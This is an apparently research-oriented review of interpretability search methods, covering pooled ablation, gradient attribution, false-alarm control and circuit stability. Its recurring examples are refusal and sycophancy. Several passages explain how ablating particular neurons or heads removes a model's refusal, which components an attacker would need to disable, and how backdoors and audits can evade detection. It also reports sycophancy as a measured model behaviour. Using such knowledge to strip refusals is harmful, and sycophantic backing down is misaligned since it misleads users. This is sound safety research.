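These neurons would be a good target for a pooled search in some ways. Liu and colleagues measured the gap between the model's scores for words that open a refusal and words that open a compliant reply. For pairs of neurons with measurable effects, the joint effect on this gap differed from the sum of the separate effects by only about 2% on average. On 200 new harmful requests, ablating 50 neurons shrank the gap by 57%, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. Ablating 200 neurons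 shrank the gap by 71%, which means that many other neurons make smaller contributions. But finding even 50 neurons among 350,208 would take at least 707 yes-or-no tests.

The results also vary between models and subjects. Ablation shrank the gap by 39% in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, and had no effect in Gemma 2 9B. For requests about suicide, the method selected a set of neurons that only partly overlapped with the general set. Ablating the general set made Qwen3-4B refuse 7 of 17 such requests that it had previously answered ambiguously. A search that averages over many kinds of harmful request could miss neurons that matter for only one kind.

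### Sycophancy and other sparse behaviours

Liu and colleagues found that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, depends on even fewer neurons. They asked Qwen3.5-2B factual questions and then challenged its correct answers. The intact model backed down on 11 of 30 questions, and the model with 20 neurons ablated backed down on none.

But the same neurons also help the model correct other people's mistakes. When users stated a common misconception, the intact model corrected it 52% of the time. Ablating ten neurons reduced this rate to zero, and doubling the activations of ten neurons raised it to 88%. These neurons seem to make the model question whatever claim it has just read, including its own. A search that measured only how often the model backs down would identify them as the cause of a fault, but ablating them would also remove a useful ability.

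Sycophancy in this model is also less additive than refusal wording in Qwen3-4B. Ablating one neuron stopped the model from correcting one of 16 false claims, ablating another stopped it from correcting two, and ablating both stopped it from correcting five. That is only two more than the sum of the separate effects, but redundancy would produce this pattern, and small masks are likely to underestimate the effects of both neurons.

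Liu and colleagues propose that a few neurons control a behaviour when later training opposes a habit from the original training. They tested eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B, and ablation had an effect only for refusal and sycophancy, the two that they think fit this description. For factual recall, ablating 200 neurons made the model lose at most one of 16 answers. If the rule held generally, developers could expect to trace trained restraints, but not hazardous knowledge, to a few neurons. That would fit the WMDP results.

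Other evidence suggests the rule is too narrow. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes groups of seven to nine neurons for plural endings, the choice between "there is" and "there are", and copying from earlier text. Models learn these from ordinary text, with no later training against them. The researchers tested every combination of neurons within each group, which means 512 combinations for a group of nine. This is practical only after another method has found the group. Finding nine neurons among 458,752 from scratch would take at least 151 yes-or-no tests.

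### Training that spreads refusal out

Some developers deliberately make safety less sparse. Coalson and Hong work with directions, which are fixed patterns across the numbers in the residual stream. Many heads and neurons can contribute to one direction. In ordinary models, removing a single direction often disables refusal. Coalson and Hong call such models "fail-open".

Their training method repeats three steps:

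1. Find a direction that the model currently relies on to refuse.
2. Block that direction and all those found earlier.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless ones the same.

After ten rounds with Llama 3 8B, blocking all ten directions raised the share of harmful requests answered from 0% to only 1%. When each round instead blocked only the newest direction, blocking all ten at the end raised the share to 97%. The model therefore develops real substitutes for its earlier directions only if those directions are blocked during training.

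Each of the ten rounds produced a direction, but only three were strong enough, when added alone, to make the model refuse over 90% of harmless requests. The last five were barely active on harmful requests. The model still refuses some requests after all ten directions are removed, so those refusals must depend on something else. Coalson and Hong suspect a nonlinear mechanism that their method can't identify.

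Another experiment tested whether the new training had spread safety across more neurons. Three of four ordinary models answered at least 85% of harmful requests after an ablation that lowered their general accuracy by less than 8 points. Models with the new training lost about 19 points before they reached that level. Either more neurons now support refusal, or refusal now relies more on neurons that the model needs for other work. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but either would make a separate set of safety neurons harder to locate.

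*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) applies the same idea to heads. Its method, attention head-level dropout, switches off heads during training so that the model learns to stay safe without them. A pooled search also switches off groups of heads, so this training prepares the model for nearly the same masks.

Pooled search quickly becomes less effective as redundancy increases. Suppose refusal has several independent routes, each dependent on one head, and a mask breaks refusal only if it disables every route. If each mask ablates 2% of heads, one mask in 50 breaks refusal when there is one route, one in 2,500 when there are two, and one in 125,000 when there are three. If each of the three routes instead has five heads and fails when it loses any of them, about one mask in 1,100 breaks refusal.

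Three heads among 1,024 would still be sparse, so redundancy can make a search fail by breaking additivity even when the sparsity assumption holds. If training also spreads each route over many components, neither assumption holds. This helps a defender, because an attacker with the model's weights would struggle to find a short list of heads to disable. It also means that an auditor who finds no refusal heads can't tell whether the model has reliable backups or the search was too weak.

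### Behaviours with no pooled test

Nobody appears to have published a pooled search for the components behind refusal, deception or sabotage in language models. The evidence on refusal comes from ablating components one at a time, comparing models and ranking components by other methods. The closest experiment on backdoors is by Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, who studied an image classifier and already knew the trigger.

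Of the behaviours that researchers have traced to a few neurons, sycophancy is the most similar to deception, but it is much easier to score because the first word of a reply often shows whether the model agrees with a false claim. To score deception, an experimenter must also establish what the model had reason to believe, and sabotage may appear only over the course of a long task. These difficulties make each evaluation slower and its result noisier, so a search would be practical only if the behaviour depended on very few components.

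A backdoor might depend on few enough components for pooled testing to work, since it links a specific trigger to a specific response. But if the test prompts don't contain the trigger, the backdoor won't activate, and ablating its components won't change the score.

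## The cost of pooled testing against other ways of searching

Bair and colleagues write that their pooled search needs up to 50 times fewer evaluations, a figure that compares it with the greedy search. The greedy search takes 5,120 evaluations to choose five heads in Llama 3.1 8B, while the final pooled searches take 100 or 200. The one-at-a-time search takes 1,024, or 5 to 10 times as many as pooling. For mathematics, code and rhyming, the heads it finds do more damage than those from a typical pooled search, but for swearing they do less. At ten minutes per evaluation, a pooled search with 200 masks takes 33 hours, the one-at-a-time search a week and the greedy search five weeks.

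An experimenter could also shorten the one-at-a-time search by asking fewer questions per head. Ten questions per head require 10,240 answers, about as many as 100 masks with 100 questions each. But the standard error for each head would then be about 13 points, compared with 8.7 points for the pooled search under the earlier noise budget. Pooling therefore measures each head more precisely with about the same number of answers, even if the background damage is as large as that budget assumes.

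### The cost of choosing settings

These counts cover only the final search. Bair and colleagues advise trying 100, 200 and 300 masks, each with 1%, 2% and 5% of the heads ablated. Running the nine combinations separately takes

3 × (100 + 200 + 300) = 1,800 evaluations,

plus nine more to test the lists they produce. That is about three-quarters more than the one-at-a-time search, which has no such settings to choose. Bair and colleagues also experimented with up to 400 masks and shares of up to 10%, so their own tuning may have cost more.

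A more careful design would halve the number of evaluations, to 900 for the whole grid. If the experimenter builds the 300 masks at each share as three balanced sets of 100, the first 100 and the first 200 can serve as the smaller searches. A single regression can then use all 900 masks. Under the noise budget, this combined fit would have an error of about 3 points per head, compared with 4 for a one-at-a-time search with 100 questions. An experimenter who can run 900 evaluations might therefore do better to combine the masks than to choose the best of the nine settings.

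Reusing settings from an earlier search saves more. If tuning on the first behaviour takes 1,800 evaluations and each later search uses 200 masks, two behaviours take 2,000 evaluations, slightly fewer than the 2,048 needed to test components one at a time. Ten behaviours take 3,600 evaluations, compared with 10,240 for one-at-a-time testing.

It isn't clear how well settings transfer between models and behaviours. Bair and colleagues chose them separately for 24 combinations of the two. Ten of these settings use 100 masks and 14 use 200. The share of heads ablated is 1% in seven cases, 2% in ten and 5% in seven. In Llama 3.1 8B, it ranges from 1% for code to 5% for rhyming. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, because the damage from ablating the top five heads often differs by several points between runs with the same settings. A fixed default, such as 200 masks at 2%, might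 work almost as well, but Bair and colleagues do not report testing one.

The same list of masks can be used for any behaviour, but the model must still be run on each behaviour's prompts under every mask, unless one set of replies can be scored for several behaviours. For example, replies to harmful requests could be scored for refusal, swearing and coherence. Reusing replies helps a one-at-a-time search just as much.

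### Models with more components

The one-at-a-time search grows in proportion to the number of heads, while the recommended grid stays the same size.

| Model | Heads, and one-at-a-time evaluations | Saving from a final search with 100 or 200 masks | Full grid of 1,800, relative to one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 2.6 to 5 times | 3.5 times as many |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 5 to 10 times | 1.8 times as many |
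| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1,920 | 10 to 19 times | 0.9 times as many |

For a model with 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 heads in all, even the full grid would take about a third as many evaluations as testing each head once, though 200 masks might not be enough for such a model. In the noise budget, the background damage adds Nτ²/M to the squared error, where τ is the spread of the heads' effects. If τ stays the same, a model with five times as many heads needs five times as many masks, so the relative saving grows only if a typical head matters less in a larger model. Qwen 2.5 14B needed no more masks than the smaller models to produce large falls in score, which is encouraging, but Llama 3.1 8B is the only model in which Bair and colleagues measured how many of the important heads the search misses.

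### Estimating every effect from gradients

Searching with gradients can take much less computation than either kind of ablation. A forward pass runs the model on a prompt. A backward pass then computes the gradient of the score, which is how fast the score would change if each component's output changed slightly. One backward pass gives the gradient for every component and takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass.

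Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, used this to approximate activation patching, which replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another. If the output is a on the original prompt and a′ on the other, and s is the score, the estimated change in score is

(a′ − a) × ∂s/∂a.

Exact patching needs a separate forward pass for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects with two forward passes and one backward pass. It estimates the effect on a score s of replacing an activation a with a′, its value on a second prompt, as (a′ − a) × ∂s/∂a. When a is a list of numbers, this product is summed over all its entries. For zero ablation, a′ is 0, so the estimate becomes −a × ∂s/∂a and the second prompt is unnecessary.

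Attribution patching therefore takes about as much computation as four forward passes per prompt. If one evaluation is one forward pass on each of 100 prompts, scoring all 1,024 heads takes the equivalent of about four evaluations.

| Search of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B | Cost in evaluations |
|---|---|
| Greedy, five heads | 5,120 |
| Pooled, nine settings run separately | 1,800 |
| One at a time | 1,024 |
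| Pooled, nine settings with shared masks | 900 |
| Pooled, settings already known | 100 to 200 |
| Attribution patching | about 4 |

The gap is even wider for tasks such as GSM8K, where the model must write out full solutions in each evaluation. But a gradient needs a score that changes smoothly, such as the log-probability of the next word, rather than a count of correct solutions.

### Where the estimates fail

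A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, so it can give a poor estimate of the effect of ablation, which is a large change. Kramár and colleagues identify two situations in which this error makes an important component look unimportant.

Saturation is one source of error in gradient estimates. Attention weights range from 0 to 1 and barely respond to small changes in their inputs when they are close to either end. Suppose a weight follows the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and patching moves x from 6 to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. The slope at x = 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the drop is 0.02, which is 44 times too small. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model, which adds less compute than two forward passes. Saturation mainly affects searches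 that patch the inputs to the attention weights. It is less of a problem for the pooled searches, which treat the whole output of a head as the component.

The other is cancellation. A component can affect the score directly and also through later layers, sometimes in opposite directions. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9.5, the true total is 0.5, but overestimating the indirect effect by 5% reduces the estimated total to 0.025. Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass with the gradient through one layer blocked each time, then averages the absolute values of the estimates. In a 32-layer model, this raises the compute to the equivalent of about 40 to 70 forward passes per prompt, close to that of a small pooled search. They recommend it mainly for studying a single pair of prompts, because cancellation tends to vary between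 prompts and matters less in an average over many.

Despite these failures, gradients beat the three pooled methods in the earlier comparison on Pythia models. Kramár and colleagues counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest effects, including those needed to check each candidate individually. Gradients also beat the pooled methods on a pair of unrelated prompts taken from ordinary text, though they were somewhat less effective there than on prompts designed to isolate one behaviour. All these tests scored a single next-word prediction, which suits gradients well.

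### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers can now compare many of these methods on a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) introduced it in *MIB* and found that gradient-based attribution and mask optimisation were best at locating circuits, which are sets of components, or of connections between them, that carry out a task. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a later round in which three teams submitted new circuit-finding methods.

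For the benchmark, each method has to produce circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. The benchmark replaces everything outside the circuit with values from a different prompt and measures what share of the model's preference for the right answer remains. One of its two scores averages this share over the circuit sizes. A score above 1 means that the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. The table gives this score for several methods. In the table, "names" is the task of naming the person who receives something, as in the sentences about Mary and John.

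| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | – |
| Attribution patching of connections | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.99 |
| Combination of four methods | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | – |
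| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Integrated gradients average the gradient at several points between the two prompts instead of using only the starting point. In the saturation example, averaging the slopes at x = 5, 3, 1 and −1 gives an estimated drop of 0.89, compared with the true 0.88. The extra passes clearly improve the benchmark results.

Integrated gradients beat exact patching on both tasks with the Qwen model, even though exact patching measures the effect of each connection separately. This can happen because the benchmark tests many connections together, and their separate effects may not predict their joint effect.

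The benchmark doesn't show how well gradients rank heads. Whole-component attribution scores poorly in the table, but the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, so a circuit made of whole components reaches the limit on connections quickly. The benchmark also tests whether a circuit can preserve a behaviour, while Bair and colleagues test whether removing five heads destroys one. Arad and colleagues' results do not include a pooled regression.

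One shared-task entry repeatedly resampled the prompts and discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. Filtering the list of heads in the same way could improve a pooled search, and it wouldn't require running the model again because the search could resample the questions it has already scored.

### Recovering known neurons

Low cost matters most for neurons, because there are so many of them. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* scores each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B by

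|a × ∂ log p/∂a|,

where a is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's most likely next word. This is the size of the attribution-patching estimate for zero ablation, and takes one forward and one backward pass per prompt.

The researchers tested the score against neurons in layer 18 that an earlier study had linked to addition. They used 256 prompts for each of four kinds of problem and took the 40 neurons with the highest average scores.

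| Problem | Known neurons | Found in the top 40 | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 28 | 17 | 61% |
| Hours | 26 | 20 | 77% |
| Months | 16 | 13 | 81% |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 | 93% |

Forty neurons picked at random from the layer's 14,336 would usually include none of the known ones. For each kind of problem, the scoring took about as much computation as 770 forward passes, while ablating every neuron in the layer separately on the same prompts would take 3.7 million. The test was easier than a real search, though, because the researchers already knew which layer to search. The known neurons also came from a different method, so the result doesn't show what share of the neurons with large ablation effects the score would find.

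Much of the scores' usefulness comes from the gradient. When the researchers used the scores to build groups of neurons from a million prompts, the groups accounted for part of the model's computation on 9.9% of test prompts. When they ranked neurons by activation alone, this fell to 2.7%.

The same approach found a group of six neurons that a one-at-a-time search could easily miss. They help the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". In the test, the other neurons in their six layers were switched off, except for a few that are almost always important. Ablating any one of the six then barely changed the predictions, but ablating all six changed them drastically. The method found the group because it keeps the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, however small their scores, and then looks for neurons that appear together across many prompts.

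### Searching for a whole set at once

Gradients can also guide a search for components that matter in combination. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, presented at the ACL conference, replace each on/off choice with a dial mᵢ between 0 and 1. At 0 the component behaves normally, at 1 it takes its value from another prompt, and in between it mixes the two. Their algorithm adjusts all the dials together to minimise

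1/(1 + ℓ) + λ₁ Σ mᵢ + λ₂ Σ mᵢ(1 − mᵢ),

where ℓ is the change in behaviour that the researcher wants to maximise. The λ₁ term penalises large sets, and the λ₂ term pushes every dial towards 0 or 1. Both penalties grow during the search, which ends when the number of dials above 0.5 is down to the chosen limit.

Yan and colleagues compared pooled testing with a one-at-a-time search and a greedy search for attention heads that affect gender bias. The table gives each method's running time in minutes and the change in bias on the WinoGender dataset from patching the best 10% of heads.

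| Model | Heads | One at a time | Greedy | Dials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 72 | 0.0100 (0.2 min) | 0.0103 (3.6 min) | 0.0103 (0.4 min) |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 0.191 (2.8 min) | 0.208 (357 min) | 0.203 (1.6 min) |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 0.155 (29 min) | – | 0.159 (3.5 min) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 0.450 (10 min) | – | 0.366 (1.9 min) |

The new method is 229 times as fast as the greedy search on GPT-2 medium, but the greedy search selected up to 40% of the heads, far more than the five heads in Bair and colleagues' comparison. The new method is 1.8 times as fast as the one-at-a-time search on that model and 8.5 times as fast on GPT-2 XL. It also usually finds slightly better sets of heads than the one-at-a-time search, though not for Llama 3.2 1B in this test. On a second bias dataset, it did far better than the one-at-a-time search with the same Llama model, scoring 0.752 against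 0.279.

Because the dials move together, the method doesn't depend on effects adding up. In the earlier example of a backup, where the strength of the answer is q + (1 − q)b, the gradient for the backup is zero while the main heads are fully on. Once q falls to 0.5, that gradient is no longer zero, so the search may find the backup. Yan and colleagues did not test this on known backup heads. The table covers only sets of 10% of the heads, but in a test on LLaMA 13B the method also found a set of ten components: eight heads and all the neurons in two layers. The penalties also need tuning, and gradient descent may settle on a set that isn't the best.

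### When pooling is the better choice

Pooling has the clearest advantage when the score depends on full replies, because a gradient cannot pass directly through the model's choice of words or through an outside judge that returns only a verdict. A researcher could instead use the probability that a reply opens with a refusal, but Liu, Li and Wu found that neurons that control the wording of a refusal may have little effect on compliance. With 100 prompts, a search with 100 masks produces 10,000 replies to judge, compared with 102,400 for the one-at-a-time search. The full tuning grid produces 180,000, so reusing known settings matters most in this case.

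Some experimenters also can't compute gradients. A backward pass has to keep many intermediate results in memory, and software built only to run a model may not support it. Pooling requires only switching off components and seeing the scores, which a developer might let an outside auditor do without sharing the weights.

Gradients may also be less accurate for large components such as whole layers, because removing a layer is a much bigger change than removing a head. For those, Kramár and colleagues suggest trying ordinary patching first, and pooled methods if that would take too many passes. Testing the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B one at a time takes only 32 evaluations, so pooling is useful mainly when the experimenter also wants to test each position in a long text separately.

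Pooling works best when a few components have strong effects. If the researcher needs a complete ranking of a thousand heads, testing them one at a time is often worth the extra computation. If interactions between components matter, the number of tests needed for pooling rises quickly. Butler and colleagues, for example, used 5,000 masks for a block of only 96 heads.

### A gradient shortlist with a pooled check

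Gradients and pooled tests can also be combined. Kramár and colleagues rank components by gradient, then patch the top candidates one at a time, which exposes any false alarms. Components that the gradient wrongly ranks low are harder to find, so the researchers also run Subsampling, their method based on random pools, on all the components outside the top 1,024. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the largest effect the shortlist could have missed. In one experiment, the limit fell to the true size of the largest missed effect fairly early. In another, where nothing large was missing, it kept falling as they added more pools.

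A similar procedure might suit refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, but it is only a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it with full replies:

1. Rank all 1,024 heads by a gradient estimate of their effect on the probability of a refusal, at a cost of about four evaluations.
2. Ablate the top 50 heads one at a time, with a judge scoring full replies. This takes 50 evaluations.
3. Divide the other 974 heads into 49 masks of about 20, score each mask in the same way, and test the members of any mask that sharply reduces refusal.

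If the last step finds nothing, the total is about 103 evaluations, roughly as many as a small pooled search needs, and the experimenter will have tested every shortlisted head individually. Pooling the shortlist would save little. If five of the 50 heads matter, even a perfect scheme of yes-or-no tests needs at least 22 evaluations, and a practical one would need more. Pooling suits the remaining heads better because most of those pools should test negative, and each negative result clears about 20 heads.

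When a mask ablates 20 heads, the damage from the others could still hide a head with a small effect. Every step could also miss backup heads, because the gradient is computed on the intact model and a mask reveals a backup head only if it also ablates the heads that the backup replaces.

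## What follow-up tests show about the heads a search returns

Ablating a head tests only whether the behaviour gets worse without it. Researchers often want to claim more, for example that a head recognises harmful requests or signals the model to perform addition, but those claims need other tests.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablate the head and see whether the behaviour suffers |
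| Sufficiency | Keep the head, ablate most of the others, and see whether the behaviour survives |
| Decodability | Train a simple classifier to read information from the head's output |
| Repair | Ablate the head, then restore its normal output on the same prompt and see whether the damage goes away |
| Transfer | Copy the head's output from one prompt into another and see whether the model switches to the first prompt's computation |

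A pooled search tests only whether heads are necessary, and Bair and colleagues report that the heads they found are not sufficient. Whether a head needs other properties depends on the use. An attacker who wants to switch off refusal needs only heads that are necessary for it. A developer who wants to monitor a head's output needs that output to be decodable, and one who wants to trigger refusal by setting the output needs something closer to transfer.

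### Selective heads in three models

In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Philip Quirke of the AI company Martian tested every claim in the table except sufficiency. He used Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model answered 25 prompts of six kinds: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers such as odd or prime, dates, clock times, and factual questions as a control. That gives 18 combinations of model and task.

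For each combination, Quirke zeroed single heads and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. A head's selectivity was the fall on the target task minus the largest fall on any other task. Quirke then ablated the five most selective heads together. This damaged the target task without broader damage in 13 combinations and with broader damage in two. In the other three, the effect was not selective. Ablating Mistral's arithmetic heads, for example, lowered the log-probability by 0.951 on arithmetic and by 0.953 on another task.

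The count of 13 involves some judgement. Llama's date heads count as clean although they did 60% as much damage to another task as to their own, while Mistral's digit heads count as broad although their figure was lower, at 44%.

Requiring selectivity can also exclude the heads a researcher most wants to find. L16H21 and L15H13, which carry the two numbers of a calculation in Llama 3 8B, are not on Quirke's arithmetic list for that model. L16H21 is first on the list for clock times, and L15H13 is fifth on the list for dates. Ablating L15H13 lowers the log-probability by 0.787 on dates, but by almost as much (0.723) on another task. A head that serves several kinds of calculation can't be selective for any one of them. Similarly, a head that sustains refusal of every kind of harmful request would score badly in a search for heads specific to requests about weapons.

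Quirke also used matching pursuit, with up to 20 heads per task, to try to recover the selected heads from the two sets of random masks mentioned earlier (256 masks of 32 heads and 1,024 masks of 8). This method recovered the leading head for arithmetic in Qwen, L23H12, and the leading head for digits in Llama, but not all of the top-five sets.

Some of those misses are weak evidence against pooled testing. L23H12 lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 0.258, but the fifth head on the same list lowers it by only 0.013, making that answer about 1% less likely. A few hundred masks were unlikely to detect such a small effect. The digit result in Llama is more worrying, because the other four heads each had more than half the effect of the leading one, yet Quirke names only the leading one as recovered.

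Even L23H12 looks less specific when the test scores the model's actual answers. On a larger set of 120 arithmetic prompts, ablating it turned 9.2% of the answers from right to wrong. The figure for the worst-affected control was 10.0%, mostly because of clock times.

### A head that passes three tests and fails the fourth

The best case for claiming that a head holds an instruction comes from the clock-time task in Qwen. Its prompts ask what time it will be some hours after a given time, or what time it was some hours before. Ablating the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, making that answer about 6.5 times less likely. The largest drop on any other task was 0.486, which made the right answer about 1.6 times less likely.

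A simple classifier could also identify which kind of task the model was doing 77% to 91% of the time from the combined outputs of a top-five set of heads in Qwen. But Quirke found that classifiers did at least as well with random heads from the same layers, so this kind of accuracy is poor evidence that a head has a special role.

Repair tests were more informative, showing that the leading head, L0H0, has its effect mainly while the model processes the question. Restoring the head's normal output on the question's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it, compared with 6% on the answer's tokens.

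Quirke then copied L0H0's output from a question that required addition into one that required subtraction. If the head carried the instruction to add, this should have made the answer to the addition question more likely. The log-probability of that answer rose by 1.209, making it 3.4 times as likely. Without a control, this would look like a successful transfer.

The control copied L0H0's output from a question that required the same operation as the target. There was no new operation to transfer, but the log-probability of the source question's answer rose by 1.338, more than before. Impossible answers and answers in the wrong format also became more likely. L0H0 seems to carry general information about the prompt that the model needs to answer, but the experiment provides no evidence that the head carries an instruction to add.

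Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads whose output on the question's tokens repaired most of the damage, and all eight failed the transfer test. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and calculation task.

A failed transfer could also mean that the method can't detect a transferable state, so Quirke tried it on internal states known to carry a task. One was a function vector, a pattern computed from worked examples that can set which task a model does. Adding it to an incomplete Qwen prompt raised the success rate from 27% to 80%, but it had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task. In a tiny model trained to add and subtract, the method could override the instruction in one of three training runs. Quirke therefore does not conclude that the real models lack a transferable state.

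### False alarms among a thousand heads

Suppose no head matters for some behaviour, and an experimenter flags every head whose estimated effect would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Among 1,024 heads, that produces about 51 false alarms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration of this mistake, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for the number of regions tested. The 2025 paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, where some of the internal activity still correlated with whether a film review was positive.

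The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα/m,

and accepts the first k heads. Under its standard assumptions, the expected share of false alarms among the accepted heads is at most α. With α at 5%, five heads pass if the fifth-smallest p-value is below 0.00024.

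Either correction is hard to pass with a small pooled search. Under the earlier noise budget, 100 masks give an error of 8.7 points per head. The strongest mathematics head in Llama 3.1 8B, with an effect of 28 points, would have a p-value of about 0.0007. It would fail the Bonferroni correction, which requires an estimated effect of about 34 points, and would also fail Benjamini–Hochberg unless many other heads had p-values as small.

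Testing a shortlist on new questions solves most of this problem. In the earlier example of 20 heads tested on 500 questions each, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/20, so an estimated effect of about 5 points is enough to be significant. The questions must be new because a head can rank highly on the original ones partly by luck.

Bair and colleagues' best held-out evidence is the damage their GSM8K heads did to Arithmetic, which the search never used. Their evidence on swearing is weaker because the search had already used half of the prompts in the final test.

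An experimenter also needs enough random sets of heads for comparison. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied 12 sets of 100 heads in a model that answers questions about images. They compared most of these sets with 20 random sets drawn from the same layers. If a chosen set beats all 20, its p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is too large to remain significant after correction for 12 comparisons. They compared the two most promising sets with 250 random sets, and both beat all 250, giving each a corrected p-value of 12/251, or 0.048.

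That test measured whether the heads were necessary, by preventing them from attending to the image. Kadir and Sonntag also forced the heads to attend to a chosen part of the image, to see whether this would steer the model's answer. None of the 12 sets steered it significantly better than random heads. The scores of single random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a researcher who had drawn only one could have reached very different conclusions depending on which set it was.

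### Error control for safety neurons

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to safety neurons. They counted each neuron's two input computations separately, which gives 1,060,864 candidates in Qwen 2.5 7B. They recorded every candidate's activation on 200 harmful requests, 200 harmless requests and 200 general-knowledge questions, then selected neurons as follows:

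1. Keep those that are more active on average for harmful requests than for harmless ones.
2. Run a Welch t-test on each difference, and apply Benjamini–Hochberg at 5%.
3. Discard neurons that also respond strongly to the general-knowledge questions. The cut-off is halfway between a neuron's average for harmless requests and its average for harmful ones.
4. Rank the rest by how well each one separates harmful from harmless requests, and take the top 1,000 or 2,500.

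The error control covers only the claim that a neuron's average activation differs between the two sets of requests. A neuron that responds to the topic of crime, or to the style of one dataset, can pass the test without affecting refusal. Zhao and colleagues write that the two distributions differ on almost every neuron, so the test excludes few neurons and the last step needs a fixed limit.

Their evidence that the neurons affect refusal comes from a separate experiment in which they held about 2,500 selected neurons in Qwen 2.5 7B at their average values for harmful requests. The average success rate of four jailbreak attacks fell from 24.1% to 1.7%, but the model also refused 12.5% of harmless requests, and its general usefulness score fell from 7.40 to 5.87. When a detector turned on the intervention only for suspicious requests, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time and the usefulness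 score was 7.36.

This shows that setting the neurons can trigger refusal, but showing that refusal depends on them would require ablating them. Zhao and colleagues also compared their selection with an older method that uses a trained classifier. The older method needed 9,664 neurons to reduce attacks to 2.6%, with a usefulness score of 5.50. The new selection clearly needs fewer neurons, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that reduction comes from error control, since the filter for general-knowledge questions and the ranking also differ.

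### How much a list changes with the data

A list of heads can pass a significance test and still change when the experimenter uses different prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for circuits made of connections. In GPT-2 small, they calculated each connection's exact effect for each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When they estimated the effects with gradients instead, it often exceeded the mean.

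Averaging removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. Strong components should therefore stay on the list, while those near the cut-off are sometimes added or dropped.

The circuits changed considerably when the data was resampled. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 random resamples of each dataset, repeated the gradient-based search on each, and compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either or both. The average was 0.561, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their connections.

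Changing the method had a larger effect. For one task in Llama 3.2 1B, a different way of averaging and patching reduced the index to 0.086. The two circuits had 10 and 28 connections, so an index of 0.086 means they shared only three.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. This standard is hard to meet with a list of five heads, because two lists that share four heads score only 0.67. At least two-fifths of the pairs of runs would have to return the same five heads. The greedy and one-at-a-time searches for mathematics heads share three of their five heads, which gives an index of 0.43. For short lists, reporting how often each head appears is more useful.

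Rewording the prompts may be a bigger problem than resampling them. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, made circuits more stable under resampling by using a better gradient estimate. But when they put the same grammatical task into different sentence templates, GPT-2 small used two groups of circuits that barely overlapped. By contrast, Méloux and colleagues found an average index of 0.799 after paraphrasing. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts, while Méloux and colleagues averaged over datasets, which can blend several circuits into one. If Wu and colleagues are right, a list of refusal heads found with plainly worded requests may not cover requests written as stories or code.

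### When a search finds nothing

A pooled search that returns no heads does not show that a model lacks the behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has hazardous knowledge, although Bair and colleagues could not trace it to a small set of heads.

An auditor who wants to declare a model clean should worry more about missed components than about false alarms. The auditor can rule out a false alarm with one more evaluation, by ablating the head alone and seeing no effect, but has no reason to retest a head that the search didn't flag. Méloux and colleagues warn that unstable results can lead to "unjustified confidence in a model's safety properties".

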